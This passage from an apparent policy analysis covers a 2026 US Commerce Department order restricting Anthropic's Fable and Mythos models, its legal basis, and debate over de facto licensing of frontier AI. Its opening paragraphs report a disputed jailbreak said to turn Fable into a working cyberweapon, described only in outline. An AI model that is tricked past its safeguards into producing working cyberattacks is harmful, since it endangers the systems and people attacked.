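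The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that could turn Fable into a working cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

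Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The method had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company thought no AI developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that requiring this of every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

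An independent laboratory could settle most of this by trying the same method on Fable and GPT-5.5. If only Fable produced working attacks on serious, previously unknown flaws, Sacks would be right about the danger. If the two performed about equally, it would be hard to explain why the government restricted only Anthropic.

On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners from the order for Mythos. Bove puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company promised to give the government early access to future frontier models for testing and to assign research teams to work with it. The government had gained considerable influence over Anthropic in less than three weeks without buying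 any of its shares.

#### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which can immediately require a company to get a license, without the public comment that usually precedes new regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited a law on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services.

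Treating a conversation with a chatbot as an export was new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought the department lacked this power. Harvard Law Review calls the question unsettled.

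Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, and much better than the one for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He thought export controls fit model weights best. But Fable's ordinary users never receive its weights, so a rule about weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people who might fix the jailbreak.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A ruling would help answer the legal question, but the court may decide there is nothing left to rule on now that the department has lifted the controls.

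#### Licensing in practice

The order came ten days after Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models and explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any licensing scheme without a basis in law. That confidence looks misplaced, since Anthropic shut off its models within hours and got them back through negotiation, not a court ruling.

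On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release in July. In August it reportedly finished its framework for voluntary reviews but declined to publish it.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this is, in effect, a licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare, repeats the argument and examines how little the public knows about the framework. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that companies that saw what happened to Anthropic will treat the government's requests as orders. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified.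 He objects to the president having this power without published rules or a clear right to go to court, because a president could use it to favor friends and punish critics.

Conner criticizes the administration, but people with quite different politics agree with him about licensing. Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation, told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the voluntary program an involuntary approval system.

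#### Customer, regulator or owner

Defenders of the administration can reply that a government choosing its suppliers is ordinary procurement. This is a good answer to complaints that the Pentagon stopped using Claude, since any customer may reject a product whose terms it dislikes. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic left the Pentagon free to switch.

But the Commerce Department's letter restricted sales to other people and had nothing to do with the government's own purchases. The better defense is that this was ordinary regulation. Aviation officials can ground an unsafe airliner without nationalizing its manufacturer. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

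The comparison with aviation makes clear how far the government still is from owning these companies.

| Power an owner would have | What the government did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose which models its agencies use | Pentagon excluded Claude |
| Stop a public release | Commerce order led Anthropic to withdraw two models; OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 on request |
| Choose who gets early access | Exempted trusted partners for Mythos |
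| Make a company do particular work | Threatened Anthropic, but did not follow through |
| Decide what to train next | No public sign of this |
| Appoint managers or take profits | No public sign of this |

The government has shown that it can control a model's release, which may be enough to keep a dangerous product off the market. It has not taken over research, and stopping a release does not protect the model's weights from a spy who can copy them from the company's computers. Aschenbrenner predicted that frightening demonstrations, perhaps of AI hacking, would push Washington toward a single project. In April, Mythos's hacking abilities alarmed officials, who responded with reviews and export controls. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but so far events look more like what Cheng and Katzke expected.

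How much control the government now has depends largely on the unpublished framework. Conner asks which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The clearest test would be a company releasing a powerful model after officials had asked it to wait. The reviews would be voluntary if nothing happened to the company, but would amount to licensing if the Commerce Department sent another letter.
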